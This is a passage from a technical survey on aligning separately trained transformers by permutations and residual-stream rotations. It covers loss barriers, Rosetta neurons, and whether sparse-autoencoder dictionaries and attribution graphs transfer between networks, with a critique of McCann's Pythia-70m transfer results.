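Here $X_\ell$ has one row per token, and $N$ divides each row by its root mean square. A rotation $G$ leaves the length of a vector unchanged, so $N(XG) = N(X)G$. The normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which breaks this equality. However, the next operation multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$, and $\big(N(X)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big) W = N(X)\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, W\big)$, so a researcher can fold the gains $\gamma$ into $W$ and remove them from the normalisation. The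 older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and a researcher can move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

Suppose a researcher then tries to use a different rotation $G_\ell$ at every layer, so that $X'_\ell = X_\ell G_\ell$. The matrices that read from the stream can undo $G_\ell$, and the matrices that write to it can apply $G_{\ell+1}$. But the block's output joins a stream that is still in the old coordinates:

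$$X'_{\ell+1} = X_\ell G_\ell + F_\ell(N(X_\ell))\, G_{\ell+1}.$$

This should equal $X_{\ell+1} G_{\ell+1}$, which is $X_\ell G_{\ell+1} + F_\ell(N(X_\ell))\, G_{\ell+1}$. The two agree only if $X_\ell G_\ell = X_\ell G_{\ell+1}$. Over many inputs, the rows of $X_\ell$ span the stream's space, so $G_\ell$ and $G_{\ell+1}$ must be the same rotation. The connection that carries $X_\ell$ forward has no weights to convert one set of coordinates into another. The same argument applies at every layer, so the whole network must share a single rotation.

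Neurons and heads, by contrast, can have a different order in every layer. A rotation fitted to activations, like McCann's, can also vary between layers.

### Barriers between small transformers

Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to transformers. They collect all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream and solve a Procrustes problem to find the rotation that best aligns the two networks' weights. They then match heads and neurons in the rotated coordinates and repeat both steps, because the best rotation and the best pairing depend on each other.

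Their learned matching starts from that solution. Each step mixes the weights of A and the transformed B in a random proportion between 40 and 60 percent, computes the mixture's loss on some training data, and adjusts the transformation to lower that loss. Training changes only the transformation, not B's own weights, so the transformed network still computes B's function.

The experiments used small Vision Transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches, trained from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and on its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. They also used one pair of six-layer GPT-2-style models trained on BookCorpus.

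| Barrier after | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and roughly measures how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A barrier of 4.35 multiplies perplexity by about 77, one of 1.57 by 4.8, and one of 0.41 by 1.5. Learned matching therefore brings the language models much closer together, but they aren't connected in the strict sense that the Vision Transformers are.

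Neither the rotation nor training on the loss was enough alone. Training with only permutations left a barrier of 1.58 between the language models, and using a rotation without that training left almost the same barrier.

Theus and colleagues also compared the transformations before and after learned matching. The orders of heads and neurons were essentially the same as after weight matching, and the rotation had moved by mostly small angles, up to about 45 degrees. The barrier can therefore fall from 1.57 to 0.41 with hardly any change in how the neurons are paired, which makes it a poor guide to whether they are paired well. Learned matching still depended heavily on its starting point. The barrier between Vision Transformers reached zero within one or two passes through the data when training started from weight matching, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when it did not.

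Lowering the barrier can also change the network's function. Theus and colleagues tried "soft" permutations, which blend several neurons instead of pairing them one to one. The halfway mixtures often worked better than with one-to-one pairing, but the transformed network generally no longer computed exactly what B did, so it would not count as an aligned twin.

### Larger language models

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied learned matching to models with up to about seven billion parameters. They included the matrices inside each head, which Theus and colleagues had left out of the transformation. They also transformed both networks instead of only B, which they call dual learned matching. They prove that any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single one applied to B, so transforming both doesn't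 enlarge the set of possible alignments. They think dual learned matching works better because the optimisation is easier.

The table gives their barriers on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for Pythia models of four sizes.

| Barrier after | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
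| Learned matching | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia pair, the barrier after dual matching was again 0.18. Li and Shen call the result at 160 million parameters near zero, though a barrier of 0.18 still means about 20 percent higher perplexity. The barrier was much higher, at 1.53, for a pair of OLMo models with seven billion parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how well two models align, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation also matter.

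The models in each of these pairs differ in training data, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of the model seed. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. Another pair, with 1.8 billion parameters, was trained on two entirely different datasets and had a barrier of 0.55. Different data probably makes alignment harder, so two seeds of one model might well align better than these figures suggest. The nine Pythia-70m runs that McCann used would allow a direct test.

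The figures may also make the alignment look better than it is, because Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText-103 and measured the barrier on its test set. At 160 million parameters, the original models have perplexities of about 71 and 65. Moving a tenth of the way from one to the other lowers perplexity to 45, and moving further raises it to 82. The drop to 45 suggests that the training partly adapted the mixtures to Wikipedia text. It could not adapt the endpoints, because the transformations leave their functions unchanged. The loss rises by about 0.6 from the lowest to the highest point on this path, more than three times the reported barrier, which is measured from the endpoints.

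Tests on other tasks support the same conclusion. The original one-billion-parameter model answered 84 percent of questions correctly on SciQ and 57 percent on ARC-Easy, both science tests. After dual matching, the mixture scored 64 and 37 percent, much better than the 36 and 29 percent of an unaligned mixture but far below the original. Li and Shen conclude that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't necessarily mean the mixture keeps the models' abilities.

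Weight matching, which had removed most of the barrier between the small GPT-2-style models, did almost nothing for Pythia, and at 410 million and one billion parameters it made the barrier slightly worse. Dual learned matching keeps the orders of neurons and heads that weight matching found and adjusts only the continuous part. Li and Shen report that letting the orders change as well changed none of the pairs. The pairing may already be right, with the rotation responsible for the whole barrier, or the optimisation may be unable to improve a poor pairing, since they also found discrete orders hard to optimise. The barrier measurements are consistent with both explanations, but comparing the activity of the paired neurons could show which is correct.

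In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran and colleagues got a more negative result with a different procedure. They reset part of a trained transformer to random values and retrained only that part from several seeds. They matched the heads, the matrices inside them and the feed-forward neurons by their weights. Networks that differed only in the first attention layer, or in all attention layers, were reliably connected. Networks retrained in full were connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, including WikiText-103, a barrier remained even after extensive searches over head orders and seeds.

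This doesn't contradict Li and Shen, because the matching Tran and colleagues describe doesn't rotate the residual stream or train on the mixture's loss. The missing rotation would also explain why partial retraining worked so well. The frozen layers fix the coordinates of the residual stream, so the retrained layers have to use the same ones and no rotation is needed. Resetting the whole network removes that constraint.

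In the partly retrained networks, reordering the heads of the first layer left roughly 60 to 90 percent of the original barrier on four small datasets. Aligning the inside of each head as well reduced it to between 7 and 12 percent. In Li and Shen's experiments, leaving out the matrices between $W_V$ and $W_O$ raised the barrier from 0.18 to 0.37 at 160 million parameters. Permutation alone therefore doesn't fully align attention heads, even where the residual coordinates already agree.

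### Whether matched neurons do the same job

A permutation pairs every neuron with one in the other network, even if it has no real counterpart there. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found clear counterparts for only about 1.3 percent of neurons in models trained from different random seeds. If that figure is typical, an alignment pairs most neurons with the best available match rather than a real counterpart.

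The share of neurons that match across models seems to shrink as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models from four families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran around 10 million tokens of text through each pair of models and looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons, one from each model, whose activity makes them each other's most correlated match. Their number grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

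Dravid and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited capacity. They assume that a network has $N$ neurons and more features than neurons, and that the importance of the feature ranked $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The network has to decide how cleanly to represent each feature in a single neuron. If $s_r$ measures how strongly feature $r$ stands out from the others mixed into its neuron, the best allocation solves

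$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the budget per neuron. The solution is $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. Adding up these values gives a total that grows like $r_0^\beta$. Since the total is limited to $\kappa N$, the cutoff grows like $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons. A power of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.7. Important features get a neuron almost to themselves, and the same ones do so in every network. The rest share neurons in combinations that differ from network to network, which no permutation can match.

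The model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective in larger networks, which matches the measurements. In Pythia, for example, the output weights of Rosetta neurons concentrated on fewer tokens as the models grew, while those of other neurons stayed unselective. One Rosetta neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, while a JavaScript-related neuron without a counterpart scored 0.09. Removing the Rosetta neurons also sharply damaged the language model, so they matter more than their minority share of its neurons suggests.

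Two features of the method limit what we can conclude about permutation alignment. The models came from different families, so they differed in training data and design as well as seed, and two seeds of one model might share more. The search also compared all neurons regardless of layer, whereas a permutation can only pair neurons in the same layer. The kind of alignment that Ainsworth and colleagues introduced may therefore be unable to match some Rosetta pairs.

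How much this matters depends on whether single neurons are good units of explanation. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they thought neurons mostly were not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They find that feed-forward neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons.

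If they are right, permutations are much more useful for transferring interpretations. Neurons can be reordered but not rotated, so a researcher who has explained neuron 17 of A only has to find its partner in B. This requires no dictionary, so a dictionary's seed can't add disagreement. The rotation of the residual stream changes the coordinates of a neuron's weights but not its activity on any input, so the researcher can match neurons by activity without finding that rotation or reaching a low barrier.

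But neurons can be easy to interpret without being the same in both networks. As with the dictionaries for coloured shapes, one network might have separate neurons for "blue" and "square" and the other a neuron for blue squares. All three neurons are easy to explain, but no reordering makes the two networks' neurons correspond. The results on Rosetta neurons suggest that an explanation is most likely to transfer if it is built from the cleanest and most important neurons. They also suggest that the correlation between each neuron and its partner is a better guide than the barrier between the networks to which parts will transfer.

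## What exact symmetry guarantees and what approximate alignment leaves open

Alignment never makes two separately trained networks match exactly, but the exact case shows what would transfer if alignment were perfect and which of those guarantees disappear when it isn't. The derivations below are original unless credited to a named paper.

### A dictionary for a rotated network

Suppose that on every input, network B's activation is $x' = Px$, where $x$ is network A's activation and $P$ is an orthogonal matrix. $P$ could be a reordering of neurons or a rotation of the residual stream. A's dictionary has an encoder matrix $E$, a decoder matrix $D$ and the biases $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. To convert it for B, replace $E$ with $EP^\top$, $D$ with $PD$ and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ with $Pb_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Since $P^\top P = I$, the converted dictionary's scores on B are

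$$EP^\top(Px - Pb_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}} = E(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}.$$

These are A's scores on the same input, so ReLU, TopK or any other rule that depends only on the scores gives the same coefficients. The reconstruction is $P\hat{x}$, and its error has the same length as A's because $P$ preserves lengths. Explained variance (EV) is therefore the same. Rotating B's activations back with $P^\top$ and running A's dictionary unchanged has the same effect as converting the dictionary.

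In the three-neuron network from the first example, the activations were (3, 1, 0) before the swap and (1, 3, 0) after it. A feature with the encoder row (1, −1, 0) has a score of 2 on the original network. On the swapped copy its score is −2, so the feature is off. Swapping the first two entries of the encoder row restores the score of 2.

Attribution graphs carry over in the same way. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the orthogonal matrices at an earlier and a later layer. If B computes the same function as A between these layers, only in different coordinates, its matrix of derivatives is $P_2 J P_1^\top$, and its graph is

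$$(E P_2^\top)(P_2 J P_1^\top)(P_1 D) = EJD.$$

Every edge keeps its weight. Li proves a similar result for two dictionaries of the same network. If the first dictionary's decoder directions are weighted sums of the second's, $D_A = D_B M$, and its encoder rows are weighted sums of the second's encoder rows, $E_A = N E_B$, then the graphs' edge-weight matrices satisfy $W_A = N W_B M$.

The result for graphs requires more than matching activations. Suppose two coordinates of the activation, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal on every input, and A's next layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ while B's computes $2x_1$. The two networks then have identical activations at both layers on every input, but the derivatives of the next layer with respect to $(x_1, x_2)$ are (1, 1) in A and (2, 0) in B. Removing a feature that adds 1 to $x_2$ lowers A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

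An exact symmetry of the weights guarantees that removing a feature has the same effect in both networks, because the transformed network computes the same function for every possible activation, including those that no input produces. A Procrustes rotation fitted to activations doesn't guarantee this. It can show that features respond to the same inputs in both networks, but researchers have to test separately whether removing them has the same effect.

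### Training a new dictionary on the rotated network

A researcher might train a new dictionary on B instead of converting A's. Since the converted dictionary has the same errors and coefficients on B as the original has on A, their training losses are equal:

$$\mathcal{L}_B(EP^\top, PD, Pb_{\mathrm{pre}}, b_{\mathrm{enc}}) = \mathcal{L}_A(E, D, b_{\mathrm{pre}}, b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

With or without a penalty on the coefficients, every dictionary for A has a counterpart for B with the same loss, and vice versa. The best dictionaries of the two networks therefore correspond, as do the local optima in which training can get stuck.

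This correspondence depends on $P$ being orthogonal. If a matrix stretches one coordinate by a factor of 10, the dictionary can still be converted without changing the coefficients, but errors in that coordinate count 100 times as much in the squared error. The best dictionary for the stretched activations might then use more features for that coordinate. ReLU neurons allow this kind of stretching, since multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) note in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that ordinary training reaches very few of these rescaled copies, partly because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours balanced layers.

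Even if the best dictionaries correspond, two training runs may not find corresponding ones. The runs would have to start from corresponding values, and every update would have to preserve the correspondence. Using the same dictionary seed for both networks isn't enough, because it starts both encoders at the same matrix $E_0$, whereas B's would have to start at $E_0P^\top$.

Whether the updates preserve the correspondence depends on the optimiser. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent preserves it under any rotation, because the gradient rotates with the parameters. Adam does not preserve it under every rotation, because it divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient.

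On Adam's first step, this division leaves only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. A gradient of (3, 1) gives a step proportional to (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the gradient is about (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the original step would have given (0, 1.41), so the two runs separate immediately. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs causes no such separation. The separation occurs because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, which commutes with reordering and removes signs but does not commute with a general rotation.

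Singh tested this on a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 47. Each pair of copies began with the same function, but one copy had the internal coordinates of each attention head rotated. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order. With stochastic gradient descent, they remained equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, their outputs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as the outputs of two copies whose initial weights differed by a tiny random amount. By the end of training, the products of the query and key matrices, which don't depend on a head's internal coordinates, differed by 56 percent. This divergence can still have little practical effect. When Singh trained such pairs on text and averaged their weights after a Procrustes alignment, the loss rose by only 0.052.

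Singh studied networks, but the same argument should apply to dictionaries, because the gradient of a dictionary's encoder rotates in the same way as the gradients in Singh's analysis. The size of the effect in dictionaries is unknown. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of its parameters. That rotation mixed parameters from across the network, which is much more disruptive than rotating the activations a dictionary reads.

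Adam causes no difficulty for neurons, which differ only in their order. It can cause difficulty for the residual stream, because McCann finds that the rotations between Pythia-70m seeds are no closer to a permutation than random rotations are. To measure the effect on dictionaries, a researcher could apply a random rotation to A's activations, train a second dictionary on them from correspondingly rotated starting values, and count how many features match those in the first. Apart from rounding error, any mismatch would come from the optimiser, because both dictionaries would describe the same network.

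### When a small discrepancy switches a feature

For two separately trained networks, the best alignment leaves a discrepancy $r$ on each input, so that $x' = Px + r$. If $s_j$ is the score of feature $j$ on A and $e_j$ is its encoder row, the converted dictionary's score on B is

$$s'_j = s_j + e_j \cdot P^\top r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |s'_j - s_j| \le \|e_j\|\,\|r\|.$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Li uses to bound a different error, the one made in predicting scores from derivatives. A score moves by the full bound only if the discrepancy points along the feature's encoder row. In 512 dimensions, a discrepancy in a random direction typically moves a score by about 1/23 of the bound. But in a dictionary with 32,768 features, a few encoder rows will probably lie close enough to that direction for their scores to move by nearly a fifth of the bound.

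A discrepancy $r$ that accounts for a small share of the variance can still be long, because variance is measured in squared lengths. If $r$ accounts for 1 percent of the variance, its typical length is 10 percent of the activation's typical distance from the mean.

Whether such a shift switches a feature on or off depends on the feature's margin. Let $\theta_k$ be the $k$-th largest score on an input. For a TopK dictionary, Li defines the margin as

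$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} s_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is on,} \\ s_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is off.} \end{cases}$$

Under the ReLU rule, a feature's margin is its score, so the feature cannot switch on or off if $\|e_j\|\,\|r\|$ is smaller than the absolute value of that score.

Under the TopK rule this isn't enough, because the competing scores move too. In the earlier example with $k = 2$ and scores of 4.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.3, suppose the second score falls by 0.06 and the third rises by 0.06. They become 2.04 and 2.06 and the features trade places, even though neither score moved by the 0.1 that its margin allows. Li proves that the selection stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k+1}$, and by less than $\theta_k$ itself. Li's theorem concerns interventions on one network, but the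 argument uses only the distance the scores move, so it also covers a discrepancy between two networks. The selection is safe if

$$\max_j \|e_j\|\,\|r\| < \min\!\left(\theta_k,\ \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_k - \theta_{k+1})\right).$$

This condition is hard to meet because the closest unselected feature in the public dictionaries Li measured is typically less than 0.02 below the cutoff.

A dictionary can lose a feature in this way and still reconstruct activations almost perfectly. For example, suppose the activation is three-dimensional and there are three features whose encoder rows and decoder directions are the coordinate axes, with no biases and $k = 2$. The discrepancy between A and its aligned counterpart is (0, −0.05, 0.05).

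| | Network A | Aligned twin |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (10, 0.52, 0.48) | (10, 0.47, 0.53) |
| Features that are on | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Reconstruction | (10, 0.52, 0) | (10, 0, 0.53) |
| Share of squared length reconstructed | 99.77% | 99.78% |

The discrepancy's norm is less than 1 percent of the activation's norm, and the reconstruction is slightly better on the twin. But feature 3 is active on the twin instead of feature 2. If a researcher had labelled feature 2 "French" and feature 3 "Spanish", the same token would be labelled French in one network and Spanish in the other.

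McCann found a similar contrast in trained networks. After a rotation, one Pythia-70m model's dictionary captured 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the other models' activations, but the average correlation between a feature's activity in two networks was only 0.25 to 0.44. Jumps at a TopK cutoff cannot explain the low correlations, because McCann's dictionaries use ReLU. More likely, the discrepancy remaining after the rotation shifts many features' scores by about as much as the scores themselves vary, while the strong directions that account for most of the variance still match.

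### Rare features in a variance average

EV is also insensitive to features that seldom fire. Suppose a feature is on for 1 token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens. If these tokens vary about as much as others, its share of the total variance is

$$0.0001 \times 0.1 = 0.00001.$$

If the feature stopped working entirely on the twin, an EV of 0.85 would fall to 0.84999. If a thousand such features failed, EV would fall by only 0.01. Either drop could be smaller, since other features might take over part of the reconstruction.

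To detect the failure, a researcher has to check each feature separately to see whether it also fires in the twin on the tokens where it fires in A. Observing 100 activations of a feature this rare requires about a million tokens. McCann's Pythia activations come from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, on which such a feature would fire about seven times. A dictionary's overall EV is therefore weak evidence that it will detect a rare behaviour in a new network.

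### Why a low loss barrier does not make the discrepancy small

The loss barrier depends on the outputs of the mixed networks, and similar outputs can come from very different activations. Suppose networks A and B each take two positive inputs and output the average of two ReLU neurons. The neurons compute $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ in A, while both compute $x_1 + x_2$ in B. Both networks output $x_1 + x_2$, and so does every mixture of their weights, so the barrier between them is zero.

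For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (6, 2) in A and (4, 4) in B. The squared length of their difference is a fifth of the squared length of A's activation, and swapping neurons doesn't reduce it. No rotation or other linear map can recover A's activations from B's, because B's neurons contain only the sum of the inputs. A dictionary with one feature for each input would describe A perfectly, but it couldn't detect the individual inputs in B.

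Lubana and colleagues prove that if a one-hidden-layer ReLU network outputs the average of its neurons, and the loss is zero everywhere on the line between two solutions, then paired neurons are on for the same inputs. The four neurons in the example meet this condition because they are always on, but their activations still differ. The proof requires the loss itself to be zero, not just the barrier, and language models never reach zero loss.

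Theus and colleagues train learned matching, which achieves the lowest barriers in transformers, only on the mixtures' loss, not on the similarity of activations. This training may also reduce the discrepancy between the two networks' activations, but it can instead lower the barrier by moving the discrepancy into directions that later layers barely use. A dictionary would still be sensitive to those directions, because its training loss counts errors in all directions equally. Researchers can measure the discrepancy directly, rather than infer it from the barrier, by running the same text through both networks.

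### Linear connectivity and shared mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues propose a different link between the barrier and how networks work. They describe each input by a set of independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A network is invariant to an attribute if changing it, with the others held fixed, doesn't raise the loss. Two networks are "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same attributes. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, they are mechanistically dissimilar.

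In one study, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, and their accuracy dropped when it appeared in random positions. Networks trained on the ordinary photographs ignored it. The researchers found low-loss curves between the two kinds of network but no low-loss straight line, even after activation matching.

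Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned box-reliant networks on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks usually remained linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier formed between them and the originals, and they stopped relying on the box.

They also tried to create a barrier by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss that rewarded high loss halfway between the new network and the original. In one setting, 60 percent of the original training images contained the box. Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 clean photographs gave 24 percent accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes. Adding the barrier term raised this to 69 percent, and a further term that encouraged similar internal representations with and without the box raised it to 73 percent. Breaking the linear connection between the new network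 and the original therefore helped to change what the new network relied on.

Transfer, however, requires the converse, that networks with a low barrier between them share a mechanism. The conjecture doesn't imply this, and Lubana and colleagues say that dissimilar networks might be linearly connected. They point out that any weighted average of two solutions to a system of linear equations is also a solution. For instance, if two inputs are always equal in the training data, a network that outputs $2x_1$ and one that outputs $2x_2$ are both correct, as is every weighted average of them. Yet each of the two networks ignores the input that the other uses.

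Lubana and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because gradient-based training tends to make a network use all equally simple attributes. They also prove a limited form of the converse, that no permutation can linearly connect two one-hidden-layer networks that rely on attributes of different complexity. The fine-tuning results fit this converse, since the networks that stayed connected kept relying on the box. But those networks started from the same weights as the originals, so it is less surprising that they remained similar than it would be for networks from different model seeds, which don't share a starting point.

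A parallel 2022 study of language models by Juneja and colleagues supports the original conjecture. According to Lubana and colleagues, it found that models that were not linearly connected relied on different attributes of the text and generalised differently.

The conjecture is hard to test conclusively because a barrier may remain only because the search allowed too few symmetries. Lubana and colleagues thought symmetries beyond permutations were unlikely to matter much. But when Theus and colleagues aligned Vision Transformers, a barrier remained with permutations alone and disappeared once they also allowed a rotation. A researcher who tried only permutations and trusted the conjecture would have concluded that these networks used different mechanisms.

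Even proving the converse would not settle whether dictionaries and circuits transfer, because this definition of a mechanism concerns which attributes a network uses, not how it processes them internally. The two averaging networks compute the same function on all positive inputs, so they are mechanistically similar by this definition. No barrier separates them, but only A has a neuron for each input.

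## Running one network's dictionary on another network

Nobody appears to have aligned two networks by permutation, measured the loss barrier between them, and then run one network's dictionary on the other. McCann came closest in May 2026, by rotating the second network's activations without changing its weights. Other researchers have transferred dictionaries between models of different sizes, or between a model and its fine-tuned version.

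### Rotating a second network's activations

McCann used a set of small networks and the nine larger Pythia-70m models. The small networks are two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They read sequences of three kinds of brackets and output, at every position, the current bracket, the number of brackets still open, and whether the sequence has broken the rules so far. In the main group of five small networks, four reuse the first one's trained input and output weights, which stay frozen. The networks in a second group of five share no weights.

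McCann trained a ReLU dictionary with eight times as many features as dimensions at each of several points in one network's residual stream, then ran it on the other networks. For Pythia, McCann compared one reference model with the other eight at seven points, for a total of 56 comparisons. For each comparison, McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation to one batch of activations and ran the same dictionary on the rotated activations. The table gives the range of results across points in the network, excluding the input of the networks with shared weights, where the activations are identical and the dictionary transfers perfectly. The firing correlation compares a feature's coefficients in the two networks, token by token.

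| | Small networks, shared input and output weights | Small networks, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV without rotation | Below 0 | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| EV after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Firing correlation without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | Not reported | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Firing correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | Not reported | 0.25 to 0.44 |

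Because each comparison runs one dictionary on two networks, only the model seed varies. Without the rotation, the dictionary is useless on another Pythia model. From the middle of the network onward, it does worse than predicting the mean. The rotations that repair this are large. For two orthogonal matrices $R$ and $Q$ of size $d$,

$$\|R - Q\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\langle R, Q\rangle_F .$$

If $Q$ is the identity, the last term is the sum of $R$'s diagonal entries, which is close to zero for a random rotation because a typical direction ends up nearly perpendicular to where it started. The expected distance in 512 dimensions is therefore $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, and McCann measured an average of 31.99.

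The nearest permutation was only slightly closer, at a distance of 29.6. By the same formula, the 512 entries it selects, one from each row and column of $R$, average about 0.14. They would all be 1 if the two models differed only in the order of their coordinates. A matching algorithm can also find entries of about 0.14 in a random 512-dimensional rotation, where entries are typically about 0.04 in magnitude, because it has 512 to choose from in each row.

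McCann also compared the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random rotations and found no difference. This is weaker evidence against a permutation than it seems, because a random permutation's eigenvalues also spread almost evenly around the unit circle. A random permutation also leaves only about one coordinate in place, so its distance from the identity is close to 32 too. The rotations' distance from the nearest permutation does rule one out. This result concerns only the residual stream, and neurons and attention heads still differ in their order.

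### High explained variance from weakly related activations

The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence than they appear for McCann's conclusion that features are universal up to a rotation. EV never compares the two networks on the same token. After the fit, it depends only on the second network's rotated activations and the dictionary's reconstructions of them, so shuffling the tokens at that point would not change the score.

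Suppose network A's activations have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and network B's have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A dictionary trained on A reproduces the first coordinate and ignores the second. Its EV is 100/101, or 0.99, on A and only 0.01 on B. Suppose also that the two large coordinates have a correlation of 0.3 across tokens, and that no other pair of coordinates from the two networks is correlated. Procrustes then rotates B's large coordinate onto A's. EV on B rises to 0.99, but a feature that depends only on the first coordinate still has a correlation of only 0.3 between the networks.

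One of McCann's controls supports the same conclusion. In the small networks, the dictionaries reconstructed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations at an EV of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this to show how badly transfer fails without rotation, since even noise scores higher. But it also means that activations need little more than the right mean and covariance to score well, and a rotation that lines up the directions of greatest variance provides most of what they need. The rotated networks scored only slightly higher than the noise, at 0.976 to 0.990. McCann reports no such control for Pythia.

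Part of the improvement may come from correcting the mean rather than from the rotation. The Procrustes fit subtracts each network's mean activation, while the unrotated test apparently doesn't correct for a difference in means. Such a difference can greatly lower EV. If the means are three standard deviations apart and the dictionary misses the whole offset, EV is −8 even if the dictionary reproduces every deviation from the mean perfectly. Correcting the mean without rotating would show how much each step contributes.

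McCann doesn't report how far the rotated activations remain from the reference network's activations on the same tokens. This discrepancy determines whether features switch on and off correctly, and the Procrustes fit produces it as a by-product.

The firing correlations, which compare the networks token by token, suggest more modest transfer. The rotation clearly recovers some of the correspondence between features on Pythia, where the average correlation had been close to zero. But a feature with a correlation of 0.44, the average at the best point, predicts only 19 percent of the variance of its activity in the other network, and one with a correlation of 0.25, the average at the worst point, predicts 6 percent. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranges from 15 percent at the worst point to 51 percent at the best. These figures are hard to reconcile with McCann's description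 of what the rotation leaves unexplained as "a small residual".

A researcher who has labelled a thousand features in one Pythia-70m model therefore could not assume that the labels hold in another after the rotation. Some would, but the researcher would have to check each feature's activity to find out which.

### A separate rotation at every point

If two transformers differed only by an exact symmetry, one rotation would align all their layers. McCann fits a new rotation at each of the seven points and doesn't report whether the seven rotations for a pair of models agree. If they do, the two models are close to being rotated copies of each other. Otherwise, each rotation only describes how the activations at one point correspond, and the computation between the points may differ. A researcher could test whether the rotations agree by fitting one at a single point and using it at the other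 six.

McCann searched for a symmetry of the weights in the small networks with shared input and output weights. The search combined reorderings of heads and neurons, rotations inside each head, rescaling of neurons and one rotation of the residual stream. The largest mean squared difference between corresponding weight matrices stayed between 0.26 and 0.30, far above the target of 0.001. When McCann added a term that rewarded matching activations, the search ended with a worse match in both the weights and the activations.

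This search was partly biased against rotations, because the shared input and output weights match perfectly at the start and any rotation that moves them adds to the difference. Even so, the rotation that best aligns activations is evidently not the one that best aligns weights. The rotated networks are not fully aligned, and removing corresponding components also affects them differently.

### Dictionaries that match before any rotation

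McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia model and compared the decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoder directions agree even though the encoders read from rotated coordinates, and warns that transfer can fail completely even when the decoder cosine is high.

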